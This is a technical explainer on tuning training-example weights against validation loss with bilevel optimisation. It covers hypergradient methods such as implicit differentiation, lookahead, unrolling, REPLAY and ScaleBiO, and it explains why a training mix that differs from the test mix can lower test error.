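# Tuning training-set weights against validation loss, and when it improves generalisation

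## What does it mean to tune training weights against validation loss?

In ordinary machine-learning training, every example counts equally. Data reweighting multiplies each example's contribution by a sample weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the trained model's error on separate examples it wasn't trained on. Statisticians have long weighted observations, usually by a formula worked out in advance. Using gradient descent to find the weights, possibly one for each of thousands of examples, is newer.

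A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, written together as θ. For each training example i, a loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how wrong the model is on that example. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Ordinary training looks for the θ that minimises the plain average over the n training examples:

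(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

This is called empirical risk minimisation. The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the direction in which the average loss falls fastest and moves θ a small step that way. For large models, each step uses a few randomly chosen examples instead of all n, which is called stochastic gradient descent.

Practitioners usually split their data into three parts. They compute gradients only on the training set, and use the validation set to compare versions of the model with different hyperparameters, such as step size, training time and network size. After enough of these comparisons, their choices will start to overfit the validation set, so they use the test set only for the final evaluation.

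*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) treats the weights of training examples as hyperparameters, and defines the best weights as those that minimise the loss on a small, clean validation set. Older rules set weights from the training loss, but they contradict each other. If many labels are wrong, a high loss suggests a bad label, so the example should get less weight. If one class is rare, such as emergency vehicles among ordinary cars, a high loss suggests the rare class, so the example should get more weight. Neither rule works on a data set with both problems, and Ren and colleagues argued that only such a validation set can resolve the conflict.

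### The bilevel problem

Written out, this is one optimisation nested inside another. Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, put it in this form:

minimise F(θ̂(w)) over w in Δₙ, where θ̂(w) = arg min over θ of Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Here w = (w₁, …, wₙ) is the list of sample weights. Δₙ is the simplex, the set of all lists of n non-negative numbers that sum to one; equal weighting is the point where every wᵢ is 1/n. The part after "where" is the inner problem: train on the weighted loss until no further improvement is possible, and call the resulting parameters θ̂(w), because they depend on the weights. F is the outer objective, the average loss on the validation examples, each counted equally. (Ivanova and Ablin call the outer set the test set. Anyone who also wants an honest final score has to keep a further set apart.)

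The weights affect F only through θ̂(w), so the gradient of F with respect to w, called the hypergradient, has to account for how the result of training changes with w. Grosse (2022), in the lecture *Bilevel Optimization*, compares this setup to a leader-follower game, in which the leader moves first and has to anticipate the follower's response.

*Less is More* (Das, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single parameter θ and two sources of training data. The first source has loss θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and gets weight w. The second has loss (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1, and gets weight 1 − w. Minimising the weighted loss gives θ̂(w) = 1 − w. The validation loss is θ²/2, the same as the first source's loss, so after training it equals (1 − w)²/2. Equal weights give θ = 0.5 and a validation loss of 0.125, while w = 1 brings the validation loss to zero. Language-model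 developers face a larger version of this problem when they decide how much of the training mix should come from Wikipedia, GitHub or a web crawl, where they tune one weight per source rather than one per example.

Ivanova and Ablin give a similar example with a weight on every point. Their training points fall into two clusters, each following its own linear rule, and the outer set contains only points from one of them. A linear model trained with equal weights fits a compromise that recovers neither rule. The best weights are zero on the irrelevant cluster and equal on the rest.

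θ̂(w) is well defined only if the inner problem has a single best solution. Ivanova and Ablin ensure this by assuming strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Neural networks don't meet this assumption. Many settings of θ can reach the same training loss, and which one training finds depends on where it started and when it stopped. Das and colleagues suggest choosing the optimum nearest the starting point as one possible convention, while Grosse puts the outer "arg min" in scare quotes.

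The validation set is usually small, and Ren and colleagues point out that a network trained on it alone would overfit badly. Reweighting uses the validation examples only to set the weights of the training examples, so the gradients that update the network still come from the much larger training set. When the validation set is large, training on it directly may well be better.

### Importance weights and the unlimited-data result

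Importance weighting is an older way to choose the weights, and it requires no search. It gives each example x the weight q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of the training data and q is the density of the target distribution, on which the trained model will be tested. Kimura and Hino (2024) give the derivation in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Averaging (q/p) × loss over the training distribution means integrating (q/p) × loss × p, and the p cancels, leaving the average loss on the target. Weighting by inputs alone assumes that the relation between inputs and labels is the same in training and at test time, a situation known as covariate shift.

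*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) uses numbers in which a population is 40% group A and 60% group B, but the sample is 90% A and 10% B. Each A example gets weight 0.4/0.9, about 0.44, and each B example gets 0.6/0.1 = 6. The weighted training distribution, which is the mix the model in effect trains on, is then 40/60, matching the population.

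Ivanova and Ablin prove that, with unlimited data, importance weights are a global solution to the bilevel problem. Their Proposition 1 replaces the two finite samples with continuous distributions and the list of weights with a weighting function. It assumes that the training distribution covers the target, so any example that can occur at test time can also occur in training, and that the inner and outer problems use the same loss. In the proof, θ̃ is the set of parameters with the lowest possible target loss. Every weighting produces some θ, so none can achieve a lower target loss than θ̃. With importance weights, the inner loss is identical to the target loss, so training arrives at θ̃.

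If the target and training distributions are the same, the ratio between them is 1 everywhere, so equal weighting is already optimal in the limit.

So training on a deliberately mismatched distribution can help only when real training falls short of that limit, because of finite data, limited training, noisy labels, or a model that cannot fit everything. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) finds gains from mismatch even when target data are freely available, because the number of examples or training steps is still finite. A limited model is not enough on its own, since the proof holds however well the model fits. It makes the weights matter, because a better fit in one region reduces accuracy in another, but a mismatch then beats importance weights only if something else also goes wrong, such as a small sample or a training loss that differs from the score at test time.

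### Effective sample size

Unequal importance weights make a training set equivalent to a smaller one, and effective sample size is the usual measure of how much smaller. It is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, after the weights are scaled to sum to one. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have squares of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which sum to 0.46, so the three examples are worth roughly 1/0.46, or 2.2, equally weighted ones. Equal weights would give exactly 3, and putting all the weight on one example would give 1.

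In An's example, a sample of 1,000 has an effective size of about 265 after weighting, because 100 examples from group B now carry 60% of the total weight. Kimura and Hino accordingly describe importance weighting as unbiased but numerically unstable on small samples. One remedy they list is to raise the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the effective size here rises to about 714, but group B's share of the weighted data drops from 60% to 29%. This deliberate mismatch accepts some bias in return for less noise.

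*Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) describes the limits of this measure. The measure depends only on the weights, not on where the examples lie, so two near-duplicates count as much as two very different examples. A sample entirely in a remote tail of the target can also have nearly equal weights, and so a near-perfect score. The formula never exceeds the number of examples, n, but the quantity it approximates, a ratio of variances, sometimes does. This happens because draws from a well-chosen sampling distribution can estimate an average over the target more precisely than the same number of draws from the target.

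### What counts as going beyond the training distribution

Claims that tuned weights help a model generalise "beyond the training distribution" can mean different things depending on where the validation set comes from.

In the same-distribution setting, the target is the distribution that produced the training data, so generalising means doing well on new examples from the same source. Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024), in *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, worked largely in this setting. They tuned weights against the training examples that were hardest for an ordinarily trained classifier, and gained about 1% over equal weighting on the ImageNet image benchmark. Hard validation examples worked better than random ones, which worked better than easy ones. Because a set of hard examples is not a random draw from the target, their experiment fits this setting only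 loosely.

In the known-target setting, the target differs from the training data and the validation set comes from the target. Ren and colleagues had this setting in mind, with plentiful training data that has skewed classes or bad labels, and a little clean, balanced data that resembles the test data. Here "beyond" means beyond the training mix, toward a distribution that the person tuning the weights has already sampled. Weights can only change the emphasis on existing examples, so they cannot supply kinds of examples that the training set lacks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls validation on the test domain an "oracle" method and does not accept it as valid benchmarking for models meant to face unfamiliar data.

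The unseen-target setting is the most demanding, because the target differs from both the training and the validation data. For example, a medical-image classifier might train on slides from some hospitals, validate on another and face a third group at test time. *OoD-Bench* (2021) selects models this way, on the assumption that whatever generalises to the unfamiliar validation data will also generalise to the test data. Only in this setting does the model face a distribution that nobody sampled while building it, and success depends on that assumption, which cannot be checked with the validation loss. Methods designed for this setting had a poor record when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz examined them. Their carefully implemented empirical risk minimisation averaged 85.7% accuracy on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, against 84.5% for the best earlier method, though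 they also used a larger network than most earlier work.

### Weighting, sampling and dropping

Studies of "data reweighting" and "data selection" also differ in whether they reweight a fixed sample or draw new examples. Giving the 100 group B examples a weight of 6 gives group B the influence it would have in a sample that was 60% B, but there are still only 100 of them, with whatever labelling errors and gaps they have. Collecting more B examples adds information. Medvedev and colleagues study this second case. They assume one can draw as many examples as desired from each component and ask how to divide a fixed budget, so their gains do not necessarily carry over to someone who can only reweight existing data.

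Resampling draws examples from the existing set at the target proportions. Like weighting, it adds no information, and the expected loss is the same, but the gradient noise differs. An and colleagues built a one-parameter problem with a good minimum at θ = 1 and a worse one at −1, using the proportions above and a step size of 0.5. Under weighting, group B turns up in about one step in ten, with a gradient six times as large as under resampling. Such a step moves θ by three times its distance from the good minimum, so it lands twice as far away on the other side. A run that started at 1.1 ended at −1 within a few iterations. Under resampling, a group B step halves the distance, and the run stayed near 1.

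Dropping an example is a special case of weighting, in which the weight is zero. Grosse describes how the hypergradient gives a first-order estimate of the effect of removing each example, without retraining. In practice, dropping also saves computation, because a dropped example doesn't need to be processed. Some recent methods move from weighting examples to selecting them. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, a 2026 paper, solves the bilevel problem on one training set to learn a scoring network, which takes an example and outputs its weight. It then uses the network to score a separate pool of examples, which may share nothing with that set. The network's scores therefore have to be good on examples that played no part in tuning it, as well as on the training set.

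## How is the validation loss differentiated with respect to the weights?

The hypergradient depends on how the trained parameters θ̂(w) would change if the weight on example i changed slightly. Retraining the model once per example would measure this but take an impractical amount of compute. Implicit differentiation computes it from a single trained model.

### The exact hypergradient

Once training on the weighted loss has converged, the gradient of that loss is zero:

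Σⱼ wⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θ̂(w)) = 0

This holds for every choice of weights, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to wᵢ must also be zero. Raising wᵢ adds a little more of example i's own gradient, ∇ℓᵢ. It also moves θ̂, which changes the gradients of all the examples. These effects have to cancel:

∇ℓᵢ + H ∂θ̂/∂wᵢ = 0, and therefore ∂θ̂/∂wᵢ = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

H is the Hessian of the weighted loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the movement of θ̂ by the validation gradient ∇F gives the hypergradient, with every term taken at θ̂(w):

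∂F/∂wᵢ = −∇ℓᵢ · H⁻¹ ∇F

Gradient descent moves each weight against its hypergradient. An example therefore gains weight when its gradient, rescaled by the inverse Hessian, points the same way as the validation gradient, and loses weight when the two point in opposite directions. The rescaling accounts for curvature. A small increase in one example's weight shifts the solution a long way in directions where the training loss is nearly flat, but only slightly where it curves steeply, because a larger shift would sharply raise the loss on the other examples.

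Suppose a model has one parameter θ and two training examples, A with target 0 and B with target 1. The loss is half the squared distance between θ and the target, and each example has weight 0.5. The validation target is 0.8. Training converges to θ = 0.5, the weighted average of the training targets, where the validation loss is 0.3²/2 = 0.045. At that point A's gradient is 0.5, B's is −0.5 and the validation gradient is −0.3. Every loss has curvature 1, so H is 1, and the hypergradients are +0.15 for A and −0.15 for B.

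Moving 0.1 of weight from A to B should therefore lower the validation loss by about 0.03. It falls by 0.025, from 0.045 to 0.02, because the hypergradient is exact only for tiny changes. The validation loss is lowest with weight 0.8 on B and 0.2 on A, where θ is 0.8 and both hypergradients are zero.

### Keeping the weights positive and normalised

An ordinary gradient step on the weights could make some of them negative. Ren and colleagues don't allow this because a negative weight pushes the model to increase its loss on that example, which tends to make training unstable. The sum of the weights also needs to be fixed, because multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves θ̂ unchanged.

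Ivanova and Ablin use mirror descent, which multiplies each weight by exp(−β × its hypergradient), where β is a step size, and then divides all the weights by their sum. With β = 1, A's weight in the example goes from 0.5 to 0.430 and B's to 0.581, and after division they are 0.426 and 0.574. No step can make a weight negative, but a weight that starts at zero stays there, so every example that might be useful needs a positive starting weight.

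The softmax gives the same guarantee through a change of variables. Each weight is computed from an unrestricted number λᵢ as exp(λᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, and ordinary gradient descent adjusts the λᵢ. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) weights groups of language-model fine-tuning data this way. The chain rule introduces an extra factor equal to the weight, so the same step size moves B only to 0.537, and an example with a tiny weight regains weight slowly.

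### What the exact formula costs

For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert. But software can multiply H by a vector without storing H, and an iterative solver can use such products to find the vector v that satisfies Hv = ∇F. As Grosse points out, one solve is enough for all the training examples, because v is the same for each of them. The hypergradient for example i is −∇ℓᵢ · v.

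The harder condition is that the model must have converged on the current weights, so strictly each change to the weights requires another full training run. In practice people update the model and the weights together, which can concentrate nearly all the weight on a few examples. *BLADE* (2026), a method for selecting language-model training data, derives its hypergradient in the same way and assumes that training has reached a local minimum. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that implicit differentiation is no longer guaranteed to be correct for large non-convex models, and that approximating the inverse Hessian usually reduces accuracy too. Grosse warns that influence estimates in deep learning, which use the same formula, are often inaccurate.

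### Looking one step ahead

A much cheaper approach ignores where training will end and considers only the next update. Ren and colleagues introduced their version in 2018. For each batch of training examples, they work out what one gradient step would do if example i had weight εᵢ:

θ′ = θ − η Σᵢ εᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Here η is the learning rate. The validation loss after this trial step changes with εᵢ at the rate −η ∇ℓᵢ(θ) · ∇F(θ′). This is the exact formula with η in place of H⁻¹ and a partly trained model in place of a fully trained one. Ren and colleagues evaluate it at ε = 0, reverse the sign, set negative results to zero and divide the rest by their sum. They use the resulting weights for the real training step, then compute new ones for the next batch. If no example in the batch would lower the validation loss, all the weights are zero and the model does not change.

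Computing the dot products separately would take one backward pass per example. Differentiating through the trial step produces them all at once, by backpropagating through a computation that includes a backward pass. Ren and colleagues estimate that this takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

Jenni and Favaro (2018), in *Deep Bilevel Learning*, reached a similar rule using only first derivatives. At each iteration they draw several mini-batches, hold one out as validation data and give each of the others one weight. They use simple local approximations of both levels of the problem to get a closed-form weight, which is the dot product of the batch's gradient with the validation gradient, divided by a term that grows with the squared length of the batch's gradient. The division stops batches with large gradients from dominating. Unlike Ren and colleagues, they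 allow negative weights. They ignore interactions between the training batches because solving for the weights more exactly did not improve the model enough to justify the extra computation.

In the one-parameter example, the method of Ren and colleagues gives B all the weight while θ is between 0 and 0.8, because only B's gradient has the same sign as the validation gradient. Once θ passes 0.8, A gets all the weight. θ ends up hovering around 0.8, where a step on B raises it by 0.2η and a step on A lowers it by 0.8η, so staying there takes four steps on B for every step on A. Averaged over time, the weights are the optimal 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A, although no single step uses them.

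One-step lookahead does worse when the training loss curves much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the validation gradient is (1, 1), example C has gradient (1, 0) and example D has gradient (0, 2), with curvature 1 along the first coordinate and 100 along the second. One-step lookahead ranks D above C, by 2 to 1, while the exact formula gives C a score of 1 and D a score of 0.02. Giving D more weight lowers the validation loss at first, but the steep training loss then pulls the second coordinate back almost to where it was, and one-step lookahead doesn't account for this later movement.

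One-step hypergradients are still in use. *MetaOPD* (2026) applies one to the training of a small language model on text that it generates itself, with a larger model as teacher and a separate weighting model that sets a weight for each token. It includes the actual optimiser state and gradient clipping in the derivative, where Ren and colleagues assumed plain gradient descent. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) divides the weights by their sum S before the trial step. Differentiating that step gives

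∂F/∂wᵢ = −(η/S) (∇ℓᵢ − ḡ) · ∇F(θ′)

where ḡ is the weighted average of the training gradients. Normalisation puts the examples in competition. One that helps the validation loss can still lose weight if the others help more on average.

### Unrolling more steps

Unrolling extends the lookahead by differentiating back through several training steps, as if they were layers of one deep network. According to Grosse, if training has converged, backpropagating through only the last K steps gives the same result as approximating H⁻¹ in the exact formula by K terms of a series.

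In the one-parameter example, the exact hypergradient for A is 0.15. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of unrolling gives 0.015, ten steps give 0.098 and fifty give 0.149. Short unrolling shrinks hypergradients by different factors, because flat directions take longer to respond, so a larger step size on the weights can't fully compensate. Along a direction with curvature 0.01, ten steps recover only 1% of the full effect, compared with 65% at curvature 1. Short unrolling therefore undervalues examples whose influence builds up slowly over training.

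Memory limits the number of steps, because backpropagation needs the parameters and intermediate results from each one. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps on language models with 400 million parameters, and settled on 2 because more steps made little difference. They save memory with MixFlow-MG, which rearranges the differentiation. They also run eight models side by side and restart them from time to time, so that the hypergradients cover early as well as late training. The whole procedure takes about 58% as much computation as training one model with a billion parameters, and they argue that this is worthwhile if many later models train on the filtered data. Most academic groups could not repeat the procedure. According to *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, the eight-step version needed 64 of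 Google's v5 TPU chips.

Two steps did about as well as eight, which is weak evidence that truncation does little harm. But all four settings are far shorter than a real run, which takes thousands of steps. They would all miss an influence that takes hundreds of steps to appear.

### Differentiating through the whole run

Engstrom and colleagues removed the truncation with an algorithm called REPLAY. They treat training as a sequence of states, each holding the parameters and the optimiser's running averages. Each training step computes the next state from the current one. REPLAY applies the chain rule backwards through this sequence, starting from the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the final state and adding each step's contribution to the hypergradient. The result is exact for that training run and assumes neither convergence nor convexity.

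The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much space. For a billion-parameter model trained with Adam, a common optimiser that keeps two running averages per parameter, one state in 32-bit precision takes about 12 gigabytes. Storing the states from a run of 1,024 steps would take about 12 terabytes.

REPLAY saves only some of the training states and recomputes the others. If every source of randomness is fixed, including the order of the data, rerunning training from a saved state reproduces the later states exactly. The algorithm splits the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then splits the last segment into k parts in the same way, and repeats this until it has k consecutive states in memory. It backpropagates through those states, deletes them and moves to the ones before them.

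For T training steps, this requires storing about k log_k(T) states and doing 1 + log_k(T) training runs. With T = 1,024, setting k = 2 requires about 20 states and 11 runs, while k = 32 requires about 64 states and 3 runs, which reduces the 12 terabytes to less than one. *GUILD* (2026) relies on this reduction in storage to measure how each recorded demonstration affects a robot policy trained to imitate the demonstrations.

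The reruns account for only part of the compute. Each backward step is a backward pass over a backward pass, which takes two to three times the operations of an ordinary one, and the fast specialised code that speeds up normal training does not yet support it. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, describe the compute as comparable to that of training. Engstrom and colleagues more cautiously call the method "non-trivially more expensive" than training once. The compute does not depend on the number of weights. One replay gives the hypergradient of one output with respect to all n weights, and each additional output needs another replay. This suits reweighting, which has only one output to differentiate, the average validation loss.

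Chen and colleagues also say these hypergradients predict the effect of removing training data almost perfectly. Implicit differentiation has done much worse on neural networks, which suggests that its problems there come more from its approximations than from using a first-order estimate.

However, when Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training set-ups, the exact hypergradients were often infinite or no help for optimisation. Tiny changes to the data greatly changed the course of training, so the slope at one point was a poor guide to the effect of a real step. They had to make training "metasmooth", meaning that the trained model responds gradually to changes in its set-up. For a small image classifier, wider layers, a different placement of the normalisation layers and a scaled-down final output all helped, with a small loss of accuracy. For runs that used Adam, they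 added a constant under a square root in the update rule, because the derivative could otherwise blow up.

To choose data for image-and-text models, they also avoid differentiating through most of the run. They keep a whole-number count of how often each example appears, and compute how the validation loss would change if a tiny extra amount of each example were added to the training loss at step 2,800 of 3,125. The backward pass then covers only the last few hundred steps. They raise or lower each example's count by one, depending on the sign of its derivative. The derivative is exact, but using the effect at that one step to estimate the effect of adding a full copy is an approximation.

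### Replacing second derivatives with a penalty

The methods so far all differentiate a training step or a training optimum, and most of them need second derivatives to do it. Kwon and colleagues, and separately Shen and Chen, proposed a way around this in 2023, according to *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, made it work for large language models. It turns the condition "θ must be the result of training on the weighted data" into a penalty. Writing G(θ, w) for the weighted training loss, the objective is

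min over w and θ, max over u, of F(θ) + α [G(θ, w) − G(u, w)]

Here u is a second copy of the model. Maximising over u minimises G(u, w), so u is a model trained on the weighted data. The bracket measures how much worse θ fits the weighted data than u does, and a large α keeps that gap small. In effect, θ is trained on the same weighted data, with a small influence from the validation loss.

The weights appear only in the bracket, as multipliers, so the derivative with respect to wᵢ is α [ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(u)]. Computing it requires two loss values and no derivatives of the model. An example gains weight if its loss is lower under θ, the model pulled towards the validation data, than under u, the model without that pull.

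In the one-parameter example, u settles at 0.5 and θ at (0.8 + 0.5α)/(1 + α). With α = 10, θ is 0.527 and the estimated hypergradients are +0.140 for A and −0.133 for B. With α = 100 they are +0.149 and −0.148, against exact values of ±0.15. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/α, as Pan and colleagues prove for strongly convex training losses. But a large α also amplifies noise. At α = 100, u and θ differ by only 0.003, so the method multiplies the difference between two nearly equal losses by 100, along with any noise in them.

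Convergence is also slow in theory. After K iterations, the upper bound on the squared size of the hypergradient shrinks in proportion to K^(−2/7), so halving the bound takes about eleven times as many iterations. Language models don't meet the strong-convexity assumption, so the theory only motivates the method for them.

ScaleBiO's practical appeal is that it works on much larger models. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, earlier methods that used second derivatives had reached models of about 110 million parameters, and earlier first-order methods had reached 1.5 billion. ScaleBiO reached 32 billion on eight graphics processors. It still has to hold two language models, and it saves memory by updating only a randomly chosen block of each at a time. Each update of the weights takes two backward passes through the language model, compared with three for a common form of one-step lookahead.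 A variant called SEAL drops u and needs only one backward pass, but it performs noticeably worse.

### One weight per example, per source, or a network that outputs them

Each of these methods can produce a hypergradient for individual examples. The practitioner separately chooses what to adjust, and that choice determines whether the result is of any use on data left out of the tuning.

| What is tuned | Number of free parameters | Data not used in tuning |
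|---|---|---|
| One weight or count per example | As many as there are examples; 270,679 in an instruction-tuning run by Engstrom and colleagues | No score |
| One weight per source | As many as there are sources, often a handful | New examples from a known source take its weight; a new source has none |
| Scoring network | Set by the network's size; 50 million in DataRater | A score for any example, of uncertain quality |

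Giving each example its own weight is the most flexible option, since it can separate a good document from a bad one on the same website. But because the weights are independent, tuning them gives no information about documents outside the tuned set. There can also be far more weights than validation examples. Engstrom and colleagues tuned their 270,679 counts against 57 target examples for one benchmark and 23 for another, and saw signs of overfitting.

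ScaleBiO has one softmax weight per data source. The hypergradient for a source is the average of the hypergradients for its examples, which reduces the noise in each update. Pan and colleagues tested this on a small language model with two sources, one with 1,000 clean examples and one with 9,000 examples whose answers they had replaced with a full stop. Nearly all the weight moved to the clean source. This was an easy case because each source was either entirely clean or entirely corrupted. If half the examples in both sources were corrupted, no setting of the two weights would remove them.

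If a scoring network with parameters φ produces the weights, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to φ as the sum over examples of each weight's hypergradient times the derivative of that weight with respect to φ. Because all the weights depend on the same φ, a change that raises the score of one garbled document tends to raise the scores of similar documents. This could let the network score new data, but it also means the network can only distinguish examples by features it has learned to detect.

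Calian and colleagues apply a softmax to the network's scores within each batch, so a document's weight during tuning depends on the other documents in the batch. When they use the finished network, they drop the weights and instead score a larger batch than they need, discarding the lowest-scoring share. They trained a separate network for each of three text collections, so their experiments do not test whether a network tuned on one collection can score another. The paper on transferable data selection reports that before its method, no scoring network tuned in this way had been shown to generalise to unseen data.

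## Why can a training mix that differs from the test mix give lower test error?

When examples are limited, a training mix that differs from the test mix can give lower test error than one that matches it, even if every label is correct and every kind of data is equally hard to learn. Medvedev and colleagues show why by studying a target made of separate components, where examples of one component give no information about the others.

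Each component has its own learning curve, which gives the error on that component after training on n examples of it. The test mix is fixed, and the problem is how to divide N freshly drawn training examples among the components.

### The exam example

Suppose 90% of an exam's questions come from topic A and 10% from topic B. A student has 100 hours to study, and n hours on a topic bring the error rate on it down to 1/n. If the student follows the exam's proportions, A gets 90 hours and B gets 10, and the expected error over the whole exam is

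0.9 × 1/90 + 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.02, or 2.0%

The best division is 75 hours on A and 25 on B:

0.9 × 1/75 + 0.1 × 1/25 = 0.016, or 1.6%

Error on A rises slightly, from 1.1% to 1.3%, while error on B falls from 10% to 4%. An even split of 50 hours on each topic moves too much time to B and brings the test error back to 2.0%.

The gain comes from diminishing returns. At 90 and 10 hours, one more hour on A lowers the exam error by only 0.011 percentage points, because there is little error left on A to remove. One more hour on B lowers it by about 0.09 points, even though B makes up only a tenth of the questions. Moving hours from A to B lowers the exam error until an extra hour would reduce it equally on either topic, which happens at 75 and 25.

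### The allocation rule

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let tₖ be component k's share of the test, nₖ the number of training examples it gets, and A/nₖ^α its error, where A is a constant and α sets how fast error falls. The test error is Σₖ tₖ A/nₖ^α. One more example of component k lowers this by about

α A tₖ / nₖ^(1+α)

At the best allocation this quantity is equal for all components, since otherwise moving an example from one to another would help. So nₖ^(1+α) is proportional to tₖ, and

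training share of k is proportional to tₖ^(1/(1+α))

The power is always below 1, so it pulls the shares closer together. For the exam, α is 1 and the rule takes square roots. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are 0.949 and 0.316, so the ratio falls from 9 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

Slower learning curves give smaller shifts and much smaller gains. The table uses the same 90/10 exam with A = 1. Its last column shows how many hours the best split needs to do as well as the matched plan does in 100 hours.

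| α | Best split | Error, matched 90/10 | Error, best split | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75/25 | 2.00% | 1.60% | 80 |
| 1/2 | 81/19 | 12.65% | 12.29% | 94.5 |
| 1/10 | 88/12 | 65.33% | 65.32% | 99.8 |

The gain can be much larger when the rare part of the test consists of many components. Suppose α = 1 again, and one component makes up 90% of the test while 1,000 rare ones share the remaining 10%. A matched training set of 100,000 examples has only 10 of each rare component, and its error is 1.0%. The best mix has about 91 of each, with the common component under 9% of the data, and its error is 0.12%. Medvedev and colleagues prove that, as the number of rare components grows, the fraction of the data that the best mix needs to reach the matched mix's error approaches the rare components' combined share of the test, here one tenth.

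*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) had reached the same rule earlier, for populations divided into groups. It lets the constant A differ between groups, which replaces tₖ in the formula with tₖAₖ. A harder component then gets more data, and this can outweigh the extra share that rare components get. In the exam, if topic A were more than nine times as hard as B, it should get more than 90 of the 100 hours. Common components can also gain share. In one example from the paper, four groups make up 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population. With α = 1, the second group rises to about 35% of the training data, although it is already larger than average.

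If the exponents also differ, how fast error falls on a component eventually matters more than how rare the component is. Medvedev and colleagues show that with a large budget, nearly all the data should go to the components whose error falls most slowly. If error falls as 1/√n on one component and as 1/n on another, the second component's best share shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4) as the total budget N grows.

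### Memorising separate facts

In the exam example, the best split lowers the error by 20% whatever the number of hours, so it improves the constant and leaves the rate of learning unchanged. Medvedev and colleagues found a setting in which the rate changes as well. The test asks about K unrelated facts, fact k with probability tₖ. A model knows a fact if it has seen it at least once in training, and otherwise gets it wrong. If each of N training draws produces fact k with probability sₖ, the chance that the fact never turns up is (1 − sₖ)^N, so the expected test error is

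Σₖ tₖ (1 − sₖ)^N

If the test probability tₖ of fact k is proportional to k^(−a) for some a above 1, and there are at least about as many facts as training draws N, then training on the test mix gives an error proportional to N^(−1+1/a), while the best mix gives N^(1−a). For a = 1.5, the errors scale as N^(−1/3) and N^(−1/2), so halving the error takes eight times as much data with the test mix and four times as much with the best mix.

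The matched mix does worse because most of its draws repeat facts it has already drawn. It reliably covers only facts with a probability above roughly 1/N, which for a = 1.5 and a million draws means around the 10,000 most common. The best mix flattens the probabilities, so the number of facts it covers grows in proportion to N.

The best mix also leaves out the rarest facts entirely, whereas the exam rule gives every topic some study time. Under a 1/n learning curve, the error on an unstudied topic would be infinite. With facts, the first copy of fact k can lower the test error by at most tₖ. If tₖ is small enough, another draw that might produce a more common fact lowers the error more on average.

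Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, solves the same problem and works through a case with four items, whose test frequencies are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. With only two training examples, the best training mix is 62.5% and 37.5% on the two most common items and nothing on the others, which is more concentrated than the test mix. With five examples, the best mix leaves out only the rarest item. With twenty, it is nearly even, at 29%, 27%, 24% and 20%, and gives 0.2% error, compared with 2.4% for a mix that matches the test. An even mix does worse than a matched one with two examples and much better with twenty, so giving rare items extra share helps only when there are enough training examples.

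*When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the memorisation result with an earlier model in which the mix affects only the constant in the scaling law. The paper studies regression problems where the domains share one underlying function, so data from one domain help with another. Even then, adding a second domain improves the exponent only for certain combinations of sample sizes and input distributions.

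### A better mix almost always exists

Both results so far assume a particular learning curve, but Medvedev and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers any curve. It requires at least three independent components, at least one of which has an error that depends on how many examples it gets. Under these conditions, almost every test mix has a mismatched training mix that gives strictly lower expected test error than the matched one. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a test mix picked at random from the continuous range of possibilities has probability zero of being one. An even test mix of components with identical learning curves is an exception, because the allocation rule leaves an even split unchanged.

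The proof considers small changes to the training mix around the matched one. If the matched mix is the best, the test error must have zero slope there in every direction. For a fixed number of examples, this slope is a ratio of polynomials in the proportions, so it is zero either for all proportions or only on a set of measure zero. For it to be zero for all proportions, a component's share multiplied by the slope of its error curve would have to equal the same constant for every component at every share. Only logarithmic and flat curves have this property. A logarithm goes to infinity as the share approaches zero, but the expected error does not, so the curves would have to be flat, meaning that more data would not change the error.

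This argument fails with two components, because the share of one fixes the share of the other. Suppose a test covers two facts, with probabilities t and 1 − t, and training consists of two draws, each producing the first fact with probability s. The expected error is t(1 − s)² + (1 − t)s², which is lowest at s = t, so matching the test mix is optimal for every t.

A companion result extends the theorem to components that help one another. The theorem does not determine how large the gain will be or which way to shift the mix. For example, the case in the last row of the table above satisfies the rule perfectly, but the gain is only 0.01 percentage points.

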